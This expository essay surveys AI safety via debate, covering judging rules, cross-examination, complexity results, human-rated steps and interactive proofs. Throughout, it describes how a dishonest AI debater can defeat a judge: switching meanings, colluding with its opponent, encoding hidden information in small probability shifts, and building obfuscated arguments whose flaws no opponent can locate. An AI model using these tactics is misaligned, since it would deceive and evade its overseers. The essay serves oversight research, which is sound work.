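Barnes and colleagues write that they are "pretty sure" their rule about concession is wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success, because a round about it would decide the debate. Suppose the objection has a 15% chance. If the honest debater challenges it and it becomes the next topic, their chance of winning falls from 90% to 85%. If conceding would leave them at 88%, they should concede. The judge then assumes that it would probably have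 upheld the conceded objection, when the chance was 15%.

The 88% also depends on the judge. The more a judge holds a concession against the debater who made it, the more often debaters will challenge instead of conceding. But how the judge should read a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on how the judge reads concessions. The team had no solution to this circular dependence.

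A concession therefore also commits the debater to more than it commits the judge to. The honest debater in the example now has an objection in their argument that they think is false, and can't disown it later in the debate. The judge has only made a bad estimate of what it would have thought. If the objection turns out to be nonsense, the judge has to take back that estimate and any verdict that rested on it.

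### Passages that the judge doesn't look up

Debaters have only 250 characters, which leaves little room for repetition, so the rules let them number a passage and refer to it by number afterwards, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)." A debater can also restate the passage by writing its words next to the number. The judge can trust that these are the right words without checking them against an earlier round.

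The guarantee covers what the passage says, not whether it is true. To derive *p* from a reference to C, the judge needs two premises, "C says that *p*" and "C is true." The reference supplies only the first, so the judge has to find its own grounds for the second. If a debater writes "As (3) shows, the level rises," pointing to (3) doesn't prove that the level rises, even if (3) contains the exact words the debater attributes to it.

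A judge that rules on a sentence containing "(3)" without reading passage (3) is calling something true by its number, as people call Boyle's Law true by its name. The person who vouched for the policeman had no way of knowing what he had said, but a judge with the numbered passage in front of it has little excuse if that passage is absurd. Grice's defence of the speaker seems weaker when the speaker could have checked the content in ten seconds.

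References also need something outside the debate to enforce them. Numbered passages, like the revealed parts of a long report in the 2018 game, work only if debaters can't tamper with the words. Software can prevent tampering easily enough, but it can't guarantee that both debaters mean the same thing by the words, or that either debater keeps the same meaning in every round.

### The iceberg's displacement

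The team's debaters ran into this with a puzzle about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the amount of water that an object pushes aside, and "the iceberg" might mean the ice together with the air or the ice alone. The argument needs the displacement to increase and the increase to make the water spill over, but no single meaning supports both steps:

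| What "the iceberg's displacement" covers | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |

If the opponent denies that displacement increases, the debater says they meant the ice alone. If the opponent denies that the water spills over, the debater says they meant the whole iceberg, including the air. Barnes and colleagues compare this with the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend.

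Recursion helps the dishonest debater here because only one of the two steps gets its own round. Suppose the last round is about whether the iceberg's displacement increases. The debater defends the claim about the ice alone, which is true, and the judge correctly rules in their favour. But whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge has also ruled for the false answer that the water spills over.

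So it is hard to say what the judge has vouched for. "The iceberg's displacement increases" is true in the sense the debater defended but false in the sense the larger argument needs. The judge read every word of the sentence, so the unread content is the choice between these two meanings. Horisk's Skye, who misheard Guy, could find out what he had really said, but rereading the iceberg debater's words won't tell the judge which displacement it endorsed.

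The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because with so few characters the honest debater will be ambiguous too. The honest debater can ask the opponent which meaning they intend, and with only two meanings that would be enough. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" might also refer to the displacement of air, or to what the weight of the ice displaces, which is more than the volume of ice under water. Even "weight" could mean the downward force or the mass times gravity, which differ slightly because air makes the iceberg buoyant. If ruling out every meaning but one would take more text than the judge can read, the dishonest debater has at least two left to choose from. Honest debaters also tried pointing out that the opponent had changed meanings between rounds, but this worked only sometimes.

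### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater can ask a question of at most 200 characters about something the opponent wrote earlier. The answer comes from a copy of the opponent as they were just after writing that passage. This copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose a meaning to suit that part. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the questions and answers that the questioner quotes.

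In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. If the copy says only ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, which needs the total displacement to increase. If it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy won't choose, the honest debater rephrases the question, and if it still won't, shows the judge the evasion. If copies contradict each other, the honest debater can quote the contradiction.

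The primes example contains a small case of this. Before objecting, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the claim that there are two is false. If the range had included 5, there would have been two, but the dishonest debater would have counted 5 twice, once in the numbers up to 5 and once in this range. The honest debater would then have objected to how the counts fit together.

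Cross-examination commits the debater to a set of details that the judge never reads, and it makes the meaning of the judge's verdict more definite. If the dishonest debater's copies consistently define "displacement" to include the air, then a ruling that the displacement increases is a false ruling about ice and air. The judge can make this mistake without having seen the question, but there is at least now a fact about what it endorsed, which somebody could use to hold it to account.

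The rules let a debater ask the opponent a question several times, perhaps ten, and quote whichever answer they like. This seems risky for honest debaters who are slightly inconsistent. If each copy of an honest debater independently has a 10% chance of answering carelessly, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The opponent will show the judge that careless answer, and a judge told to treat compelling evidence of a lie as decisive might rule against the honest side.

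In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Like the PSPACE theorem, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the team was already worried about what it later called obfuscated arguments. It also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of the same model, while also agreeing with its own earlier copies.

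People can't be copied, so the team proposed two substitutes for use in human debates. One lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer return the debate to the relevant round and replay it from there. The other gives each debater a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has shaped an answer to suit the later debate, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part. Alice's partner then guesses which answer is whose, and Alice wins the debate if the guess is correct. The team hadn't tested this, and a commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a side that expects to lose should make the accusation even without grounds.

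By December 2020, the team had also changed what the judge decides. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, note that it is often unclear whether to call a claim true, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. In the newer rules, the debaters give rival answers to a question and the judge decides which is better. This is even further from the 2018 game, in which Irving and colleagues had the judge look for the most "true, useful information." It also commits the judge to less. If one debater says that there are seven primes up to 20 and the other says fifteen, the judge can rule for seven. The judge has nothing to retract when somebody later lists all eight, because the ruling was only that seven was the better answer.

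The newer rules also deal with arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is misleading. Debaters can always move to the extra question of which answer is better, given everything both sides said in that round. Without this question, an honest debater facing such an argument would have no false claim to challenge.

### How should the judge decide?

The 2019 rules don't specify how much a judge should infer from a debater's silence. In July 2020, the researcher Abram Demski raised the wider question in an online forum post, *How should AI debate be judged?* He wanted a way of judging that makes honesty the best strategy, gives useful feedback while the debaters are still bad at debating, and is simple enough for a person to follow. His test case was a dispute about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time.

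Demski thought the obvious approach, siding with whichever answer seems more likely to be true, would fail whether or not the judge trusts the debaters. A distrustful judge can check a few sums of two numbers but not the claims about longer parts of the list, so it never learns the total. A trusting judge believes the debater who answered first, since that debater could choose the right answer and leave the opponent with a wrong one. Even if the opponent catches the first debater in a lie, the judge may not change its mind, because the lie might not affect the total.

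Demski also considered a rule under which the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. If neither does, the judge sides with the answer it finds more likely. Under this rule, breaking a sum into parts only gives an opponent more to attack. In Demski's imagined debate about the sum of a list, the first AI says the total is 92. The second says it is 91, and that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. The first AI calls this a lie and refuses to give a breakdown. The judge can't check either half and trusts the first AI more, so the first AI wins.

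This rule fits the stronger form of the second of the three candidate answers about what a judge is committed to, "Everything C says is true." That form shares the weakness Demski found in the rule. A debater who says very little is nearly as safe as one who says nothing, so a judge who applies it will reward the debaters who explain least. Demski rejected the rule, so he wasn't defending this view of commitment, but his objection is a good reason for a debate judge not to adopt the view.

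Christiano replied with a different rule. If no time remains, the judge makes its best guess from what the debaters said. If there is time for *N* + 1 more rounds and neither debater challenges the other's statements, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds. Christiano said this assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, the judge would know only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging. He called it an open research question what a judge can infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible for *N* rounds. The hope is that the inferences get stronger as *N* grows.

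Demski asked what would make debaters justify their claims at all. Christiano answered that a debater who gives a justification wins if the other neither challenges it nor offers one. Under this rule, the first AI in the imagined debate has to challenge either 50 or 41 and defend its own figure in the next round, rather than just call them a lie. A dishonest justification might succeed at first, but opponents should eventually learn to challenge it.

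Demski also worried that a debater who knows the debate is about to end can say something indefensible, because nobody has time to answer it. He suggested ending debates at random. Christiano thought debate wouldn't work at all that way. In his view, a judge with no rounds left should accept "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident, and otherwise say "I don't know but I suspect X." Circular arguments would do little to persuade such a judge, since its uncertainty would carry through to the top-level claim.

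Christiano's rule implies a conditional commitment. The judge treats an unchallenged statement as one that the debater could have defended, and must give up the statement if it turns out that they couldn't have. Grice's speaker had to respond on learning what the policeman said, but Christiano's judge may have read the statement from the beginning and lacks only a defence of it, because nobody asked for one. The commitment is also weaker when fewer rounds remain, since surviving one round of attack is much easier than surviving twenty.

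Under the 2019 rules, the judge has few chances to honour this commitment. Christiano explained that once the debaters disagree about Y in a debate about X, the next round is about Y alone and the judge ignores the disagreement about X. He said the team was already working on rules that would return to X afterwards and eventually penalise a debater for having made an untenable claim about it. Those rules would hold the debaters to more of what they had said and give the judge a chance to notice an error it had let pass.

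Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, thought the judge should state its honest opinion. In one version, the judge gives a probability *p*₁ that the first answer is correct and *p*₂ that the second is. The first debater receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second receives *p*₂ − *p*₁. If the judge gives 0.7 and 0.2, the debaters get 0.5 and −0.5. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, both debaters get 0. To make up for poor feedback early on, Kosoy suggested first training the models on debates between people.

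Kosoy also pictured debates about yes-or-no questions, with one debater assigned to each side, so the judge would have no reason to favour whoever spoke first. Demski said that this greatly reduced his concerns about honest judging. He still saw a problem with open questions, because two debaters who give the same answer learn nothing from a reward of zero. Kosoy replied that a learning algorithm could keep searching for an answer that got a higher reward, but conceded that the debaters would have less reason to find fault with each other. Kosoy added that a judge used to good answers might stop examining the arguments closely.

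Of the three candidate answers, commitment to the content fits Kosoy's proposal best. The judge's probability is about the answer itself, which it has normally read, and not about whether the debater could have defended it. The commitment comes in degrees, so a judge that rates an answer at 0.7 hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the answer is false, but it has if only four in ten of the answers it rates at 0.7 are true. The proposal also leaves less room for unread content, because an honest judge can't raise its probability just because the rules tell it to trust what nobody challenged. It needs its own reasons to think that the lack of a challenge is evidence for the claim. Kosoy was sceptical of relying on arguments too large for a person to take in, and had in mind answers that an AI finds much faster than people could but can still explain to them in full.

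Scoring debaters on probabilities rather than wins also matters when they state probabilities of their own. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who learns the truth and rewards whichever figure was closer will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Their newer rules instead score each debater by how much evidence the outcome provides for their figure over the opponent's. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater loses about 0.09 per claim by exaggerating.

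Christiano didn't think his rule ultimately conflicted with honest judging. If debate works, the better answer wins once training is complete, and a judge who believes debate works will honestly think the winning answer is better. But this reasoning can't justify trusting debate in the first place, and Christiano said it plays no important part in the argument that debate works. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a follow-up essay, Demski looks for a different argument for debate and ends up proposing payoffs under which one debater's gain need not be the other's loss.

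Later work at the AI company Anthropic required more of the judge than Kosoy did. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, presented a form of debate in which a human judge joins the conversation and can ask questions. Bowman wrote that the judge may find one debater clearer and more cooperative, and agree that this debater answered every point, yet leave the probability at 50-50 because the debater hasn't given fully satisfactory evidence for the answer. The hope is that whenever people rely on an answer, somebody has fully understood why it is correct, with little deference to the model. A judge who keeps to this standard is responsible for few claims it hasn't read, but it will also leave many debates undecided, including some in which the better debater was right.

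## Checking one step of a long computation

Bowman wanted somebody to understand in full why an answer is correct. Complexity theorists have asked nearly the opposite question, which is how little a judge can read and still always rule correctly. In "Debate is efficient with your time", Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this amount debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no question, it is the fewest bits, counting both the input and the debate, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whenever one debater is honest and plays well. The debate can be any length, because only the judge's reading counts.

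### A million gates and 23 bits

The simplest protocol is for a circuit, which is a network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Gates feed into other gates until the last one outputs the answer. Alice claims the answer is 0 and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
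2. Bob accepts her values or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the last gate, he can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, the value Alice gave it, and the values of its two inputs. If the gate is wrong, or is the last gate and has the value 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Alice claims that a three-gate circuit outputs 0 on the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first gate is the AND of the first two inputs, the second is the AND of the last two, and the third is the OR of those results. The correct values are 1, 0 and 1, so her claim is false. To defend it, she has to write 0 for the third gate. An OR gate gives 0 only if both its inputs are 0, so she also writes 0 for the first gate. Bob names the first gate, and the judge sees that both its inputs are 1 but Alice wrote 0 for its output. Alice could have made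 the error at a different gate, but she couldn't have avoided one, because the last value is correct if every gate's value follows from its inputs.

Now take a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, which is 1,048,576. Naming one of them takes 20 bits, because 20 is the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates. The gate's value and its two inputs take three more:

log₂(size) + 3 = 20 + 3 = 23.

Twenty of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look. At most three come from Alice's account, so the judge leaves at least 1,048,573 of her values unread. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

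The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. It must be able to reach every bit of the input, and the number of bits it reads limits how many places it can reach, even if it chooses each one based on what it has already read.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues extends the result far beyond small circuits:

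PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

Here DQC(*f*) is the debate query complexity of the problem *f*, and O(log *n*) means it grows no faster than a constant times log *n*. PSPACE/poly is the class of problems that the 2018 debates can decide if the judge also gets a hint of polynomial length. The hint may depend on the input's length but not on its content.

To prove that these problems need so little reading, we start with an ordinary debate in which a judge reads everything and runs a program, written as a circuit, to pick the winner. After the debate, Alice gives the value of every gate in the circuit, Bob names a faulty one, and a new judge checks only that gate. The new judge relies on Alice's account of how a judge who read everything would have ruled. To prove the converse, we note that a judge that reads so few bits can consult only polynomially many places, so the debaters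 can leave out the rest, and a lookup table supplied as the hint can replace the judge.

Like the 2018 theorem, this one assumes unlimited computing power, optimal play and a judge that never errs. The judge must also know the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theorem implies.

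A judge that checks one gate has fewer chances to make a mistake than a judge that reads a million gates, but its whole verdict depends on that one check. Such mistakes may do more damage in training. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), learning through debate is brittle, and an unreliable judge can reduce a model's accuracy disproportionately.

### What Bob's failure to find an error is worth

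Suppose Bob names a gate, the gate turns out to be fine, and the judge rules for Alice. We can write out the judge's reasoning:

1. If any gate were wrong, Bob would have named a wrong gate.
2. Bob didn't name a wrong gate.
3. Therefore, no gate is wrong.
4. Therefore, Alice's answer is right.

The judge has confirmed line 2 itself. Line 1 is a claim about Bob, and nothing the judge read in the circuit supports it. It is true because the theorem assumes that at least one debater is honest. If Bob is honest, he names any error there is, and if Alice is honest, there are no errors to name.

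A verdict for Bob depends on the same assumption, as did a verdict under the 2019 rules against a debater the judge caught in a lie. The faulty gate shows that Alice made a mistake but not that her answer is wrong. An AND gate with one input of 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a mistake in the other input may leave her answer unchanged.

Outside the theorem, Bob may be weak. He looks for errors but misses some, so line 1 is false while line 2 remains true. How far the judge should trust Alice's work then depends on how often Bob finds the errors that are there. Say that one in five of her computations contains an error, and that Bob never persuades the judge that a sound gate is faulty:

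| Share of faulty computations in which Bob finds an error | Chance of an error when he has found none |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% |

The judge can't tell from the debate which row it is in. This hardly matters for a literal circuit, because a computer can check a million gates almost instantly. It does matter when the steps require judgement, or when Bob can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

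Bob may also be too lazy to look for an error he could find. If he names a gate at random and only one is faulty, his chance of picking it is about one in a million. If the effort of searching outweighs a hundredth of the benefit of winning, he gains by searching only when he expects to find an error in more than one debate in a hundred, so the more reliable Alice becomes, the less reason he has to check her work. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that computation takes no effort. In practice, a developer could plant errors in Alice's work and count how many Bob finds, although Bob might be better at finding planted errors than real ones.

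Bob may also be colluding with Alice. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion by both debaters against humans as a clear failure mode of debate. If Bob is colluding, he knows which gate is faulty and names a sound one instead. This may convince the judge more than silence would, because Bob appears to have objected and failed. The main protection is that Bob gives up a win each time he does this, but that deters him only if he values winning more than whatever he gains from Alice's success.

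If Bob is weak, lazy or colluding, the judge may read 23 bits and find a sound gate, just as it would if Bob were honest and the circuit were correct.

If somebody later finds that one of the unread gates was wrong, the judge has to give up line 3. Its verdict on the answer might still be correct, since the error may not have affected the answer, but the judge is no longer entitled to that verdict. It also has a reason to doubt its verdicts in other debates where it relied on Bob.

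### Asking people about one disputed step

Evaluating a circuit involves no opinion, but many tasks include steps that only people can settle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every draft a model produces in training would be far too expensive. The paper looks for debates in which the judge needs few human judgements and the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take anyway. These debates are called doubly efficient because both the judge and the honest debater are efficient. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

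If everyone always gave the same answer to the same question, the circuit protocol would need little change. Alice would write out the whole computation, Bob would name a step, and the judge would check it, asking a person if necessary. But people disagree, so in the full protocol Alice states a probability for each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes". If the step is a question for people, this is the share of them who would say yes.
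2. Alice and Bob draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each gets a number from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as either number is, so neither debater can rig it alone. The step counts as "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability.
3. Bob lets the debate continue or disputes the probability.
4. If he disputes it, the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.
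5. If Bob never disputes a step, the verdict is whatever the last step came out as.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice searches the literature and leaves out one study, estimating a ¾ probability that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. Bob disputes the estimate. If about three-quarters of the raters find a flaw, Alice wins the whole debate, and the judge accepts her answer about caffeine because of what some raters said about one study. As with the circuit, the judge has to reason that an honest Bob would have disputed only a wrong step.

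Alice claimed only that about three-quarters of people would call the study flawed. That claim may still be true even if the study is sound, so the judge would not have to retract its ruling on this step. The protocol treats human judgement as the standard of correctness. The paper acknowledges that people are fallible and leaves open whether debate can still verify an answer when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

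The judge also checks the disputed probability only approximately, so thousands of unread steps might each be slightly off. To stop these errors from adding up, the proof assumes that slightly changing the probabilities of people's answers changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* times as much. Averaging a thousand yes-or-no answers satisfies this with a small *K* because one mistake barely moves the average, but checking whether the number of yeses is odd doesn't, since one mistake reverses the result.

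The number of human judgements grows with *K*², not with the length of the computation, but it may still be large. When people have to settle a disputed step, the judge in the proof collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K*. Even with *K* = 1, that is about 20 million. A more careful proof could probably make this number much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful of raters is enough.

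A single verdict is also only guaranteed to be right with a probability of at least 3/5. Taking the majority verdict from 101 independent repetitions of the debate would raise this to about 98%.

Human raters take part only during training. When the trained model is in use, the debate still runs, and Alice's output stands unless Bob points out a flaw. The judge in the circuit debate checked the gate that Bob named, but here, if Bob raises no objection, the only grounds for trusting the output are that training has made Alice honest or made Bob good at catching her.

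### Doing without an opponent

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, avoid relying on Bob by leaving him out. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

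If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random check finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says. The organiser may also make mistakes. If they carry out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, a bad schedule passes with probability at most

1 − *c*/*J*.

The organiser multiplies these figures together, one for each check passed, and accepts the schedule when the product falls to an error level chosen in advance. With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and an error level of 5%, each passed check multiplies the product by 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to accept the schedule, more than three times the number of requirements. Zhang and colleagues point out that an organiser who never made mistakes would need to check each requirement only once.

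We can apply the same method to the circuit of a million gates. If one gate is faulty and the judge never misreads, the judge would need about 3.1 million random checks to bring the chance of missing the fault down to 5%. With an honest Bob, the judge needs 23 bits, but only because Bob does the searching.

Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices. The reviewer can pick a random column of 0s and 1s, multiply it by one matrix and then the other, and compare the result with the claimed product times the same column. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues find that five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Their targets were at most 5% and at least 90%. Four tests would miss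 the first target, and six would miss the second because every extra test gives the model and the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. The example assumes a level of reliability for the reviewer, and nobody has yet tested whether people can do these checks that reliably.

The 3.3% is the chance that a wrong product is accepted, but the share of accepted products that are wrong can be higher. If nine out of ten of the products a model submitted were wrong, up to about a quarter of those accepted could be wrong.

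A rejection commits the reviewer to less than it would in a debate. When a debate judge rules against Alice, it rules for Bob's answer, but an organiser who rejects a schedule may only have run out of time. With a limit of 20 checks, the organiser in the example could not accept even a schedule with no conflicts. Accepting a schedule commits the organiser to the claim that it has no conflicts, which they have to withdraw if one turns up. But one such mistake is no reason to distrust the method, which allowed for a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule.

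This justification depends on checks that have a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues also studied dialogues without such checks, in which one language model questioned another and decided whether to accept its answer. On 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers it accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance there was no reason to believe an answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same questions, accepting 73.5% of right initial answers and 36.9% of wrong ones.

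### True verdicts that carry a hint

A judge can check the right step, reach the right verdict, and still form a belief that the debate never tested. Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She has plenty of true evidence that the bridge is unsafe, so she can choose the evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

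The mathematical version uses the protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step. Her probabilities need only be approximately right, so she can use them to encode a yes-or-no fact she knows that is unrelated to the question. She raises every probability slightly if the fact is true and lowers every one slightly if it is false. If she shifts them by less than 1/(16*d*), an honest Bob will almost never dispute them, and the chance of a verdict in her favour changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The information the debate reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the debate has revealed a substantial share of it.

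The shift must be tiny (below 1/2400 when *K* = 1), so the number of steps times the square of the shift reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Alice can reveal far more when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a program must find any marked item in a list, and three-quarters of the marked items are in one half. A program that searches at random will return an item from that half three times out of four, which is a strong clue to where most of them are. A program written to favour one half can use its choice to send a message, and Bob can't dispute its answers because they are all correct.

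These results measure how much the debate reveals about the hidden fact, not whether the judge notices it or changes its beliefs as a result. They show that Alice has room to steer the judge, but not how well steering works on people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addresses that question more directly, using debates that vary in style but keep the same facts and conclusion.

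Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob dispute the average of Alice's recent probabilities as well as a single one. Averaging tends to cancel random errors while leaving a steady shift in place. With an average over 100 steps, Bob can catch shifts about a tenth as large as he could with a single step, but the judge then has to check all 100. Alice could presumably evade this check by raising some probabilities and lowering others so that the changes cancel out.

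In the bridge debate, the judge committed only to the claim that the bridge is unsafe. If the maintenance crew turns out to have done its job, the judge has no verdict to retract, even if it has blamed the crew since the debate. Bob's silence about the crew isn't evidence against it, because he couldn't have won the debate by defending the crew.

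## Arguments too large for anyone to check

In the circuit debate, an honest Bob names a faulty gate whenever there is one, because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. OpenAI's debate team ran into this in 2019 and called it the long-computation problem. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it was serious because their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater can often deliberately build arguments whose flaws the opponent can't locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

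### A false total spread over a thousand blocks

Barnes and colleagues use a counting debate to explain the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many numbers in a long list pass some test. The list is divided into 1,024 short blocks. They can count exactly within a block, but can only estimate the count for anything longer. Both happen to know that the true total is 50,000, but Alice claims it is 50,004.

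Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the list. Her estimates for the halves are 25,100 and 24,896, which add up to 49,996, eight short of her claim. She adds four to each and claims 25,104 and 24,900. Bob makes the same estimates and sees that both her figures are four higher than his, but for a list this long his estimates could easily be off by four. He knows at least one figure is wrong but can't tell which, so he guesses. Alice then splits the half he chose in the same way. With each split she has to add less to her estimates, and the estimates become more accurate. After ten splits the debate is about a single block, which both debaters can count.

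If the estimates are good, nearly all the counts Alice would give for single blocks are correct. Say that only four of the 1,024 are wrong, each one too high. Bob's guesses lead him to one of those four with probability 4/1,024, or about 0.4%. Otherwise the judge checks the last block, finds that Alice counted it correctly, and rules for her false total. Each guess discards half of the remaining errors on average, so after two of the ten splits Bob can expect only one error in the part he is still debating.

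Bob won the debate about primes below 16 because he knew at every split which half contained the lie. Here he knows just as well that the total is false, but that hardly helps him.

### Knowing that there is a mistake but not where

The same thing can happen without any estimates. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors other than itself, cites a test that can detect this without finding the factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but nobody knows a fast way to tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and there is no known fast way to factor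 numbers of this kind.

The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims is wrong and that they don't know which, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, every step it checks in the honest one will be correct, and almost certainly so will every step it checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge. The honest debater could point out that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent should have found any mistake in the proof, but couldn't be expected to find the factors. So a failure to find a mistake is good evidence for the honest argument and almost none for the dishonest one. In other debates, however, the judge can't tell whether the opponent should have been able to find a mistake.

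One of the team's physics debates was about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was sure that without friction it must, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, which would make its water squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

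Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for constructing such arguments, which we can illustrate with covered coins. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F, and there is a coin on the table that nobody has looked at. She argues:

1. The coin landed heads.
2. If the coin landed heads, then F.

Together these imply F, so at least one is false. If the coin landed heads, claim 2 is false. If it landed tails, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 counts as true in formal logic because its "if" part is false. Nobody can say which claim to attack. Alice can then defend each claim with two more, using another covered coin, so that exactly one of the resulting four is false. After twenty rounds, exactly one of 1,048,576 claims is false.

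Nobody would take an argument about coins seriously, so a real debater would use statements that bear on the question. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. A debater who does this repeatedly either ends up defending something true or collects many false premises, from which it is easy to argue for almost anything.

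As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. These arguments also looked no different from honest ones. The honest debater often knows the answer through concepts or instincts that the judge lacks, and has to replace them with a long chain of simpler claims. Barnes and Christiano mapped out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each part already contained around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

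A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But a physicist may suspect an argument only because its approach feels messy. That feeling comes from having solved many problems, and it is hard to defend to somebody who hasn't solved any.

### What Bob's silence is worth here

The judge in the circuit debate reasoned that if any gate were wrong, Bob would have named a wrong one. An obfuscated argument makes this premise false even if Bob is honest, capable and hard-working. Suppose again that one in five of Alice's arguments contains an error. If Bob finds only 0.4% of these errors, then when he finds none, the chance of an error falls only from 20% to 19.9%, and the judge has learned almost nothing about the 1,023 blocks it didn't read.

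Bob says that there is a mistake somewhere, but the judge can't act on this, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a true argument. The judge will accept false arguments if it always sides with whoever makes the long argument, and reject true ones if it always sides with whoever doubts it. If the judge asserts that Alice's total is correct, it is committed to that total and has to retract it if somebody counts the whole list and gets a different number. But it is no more entitled to the total than it was before the debate.

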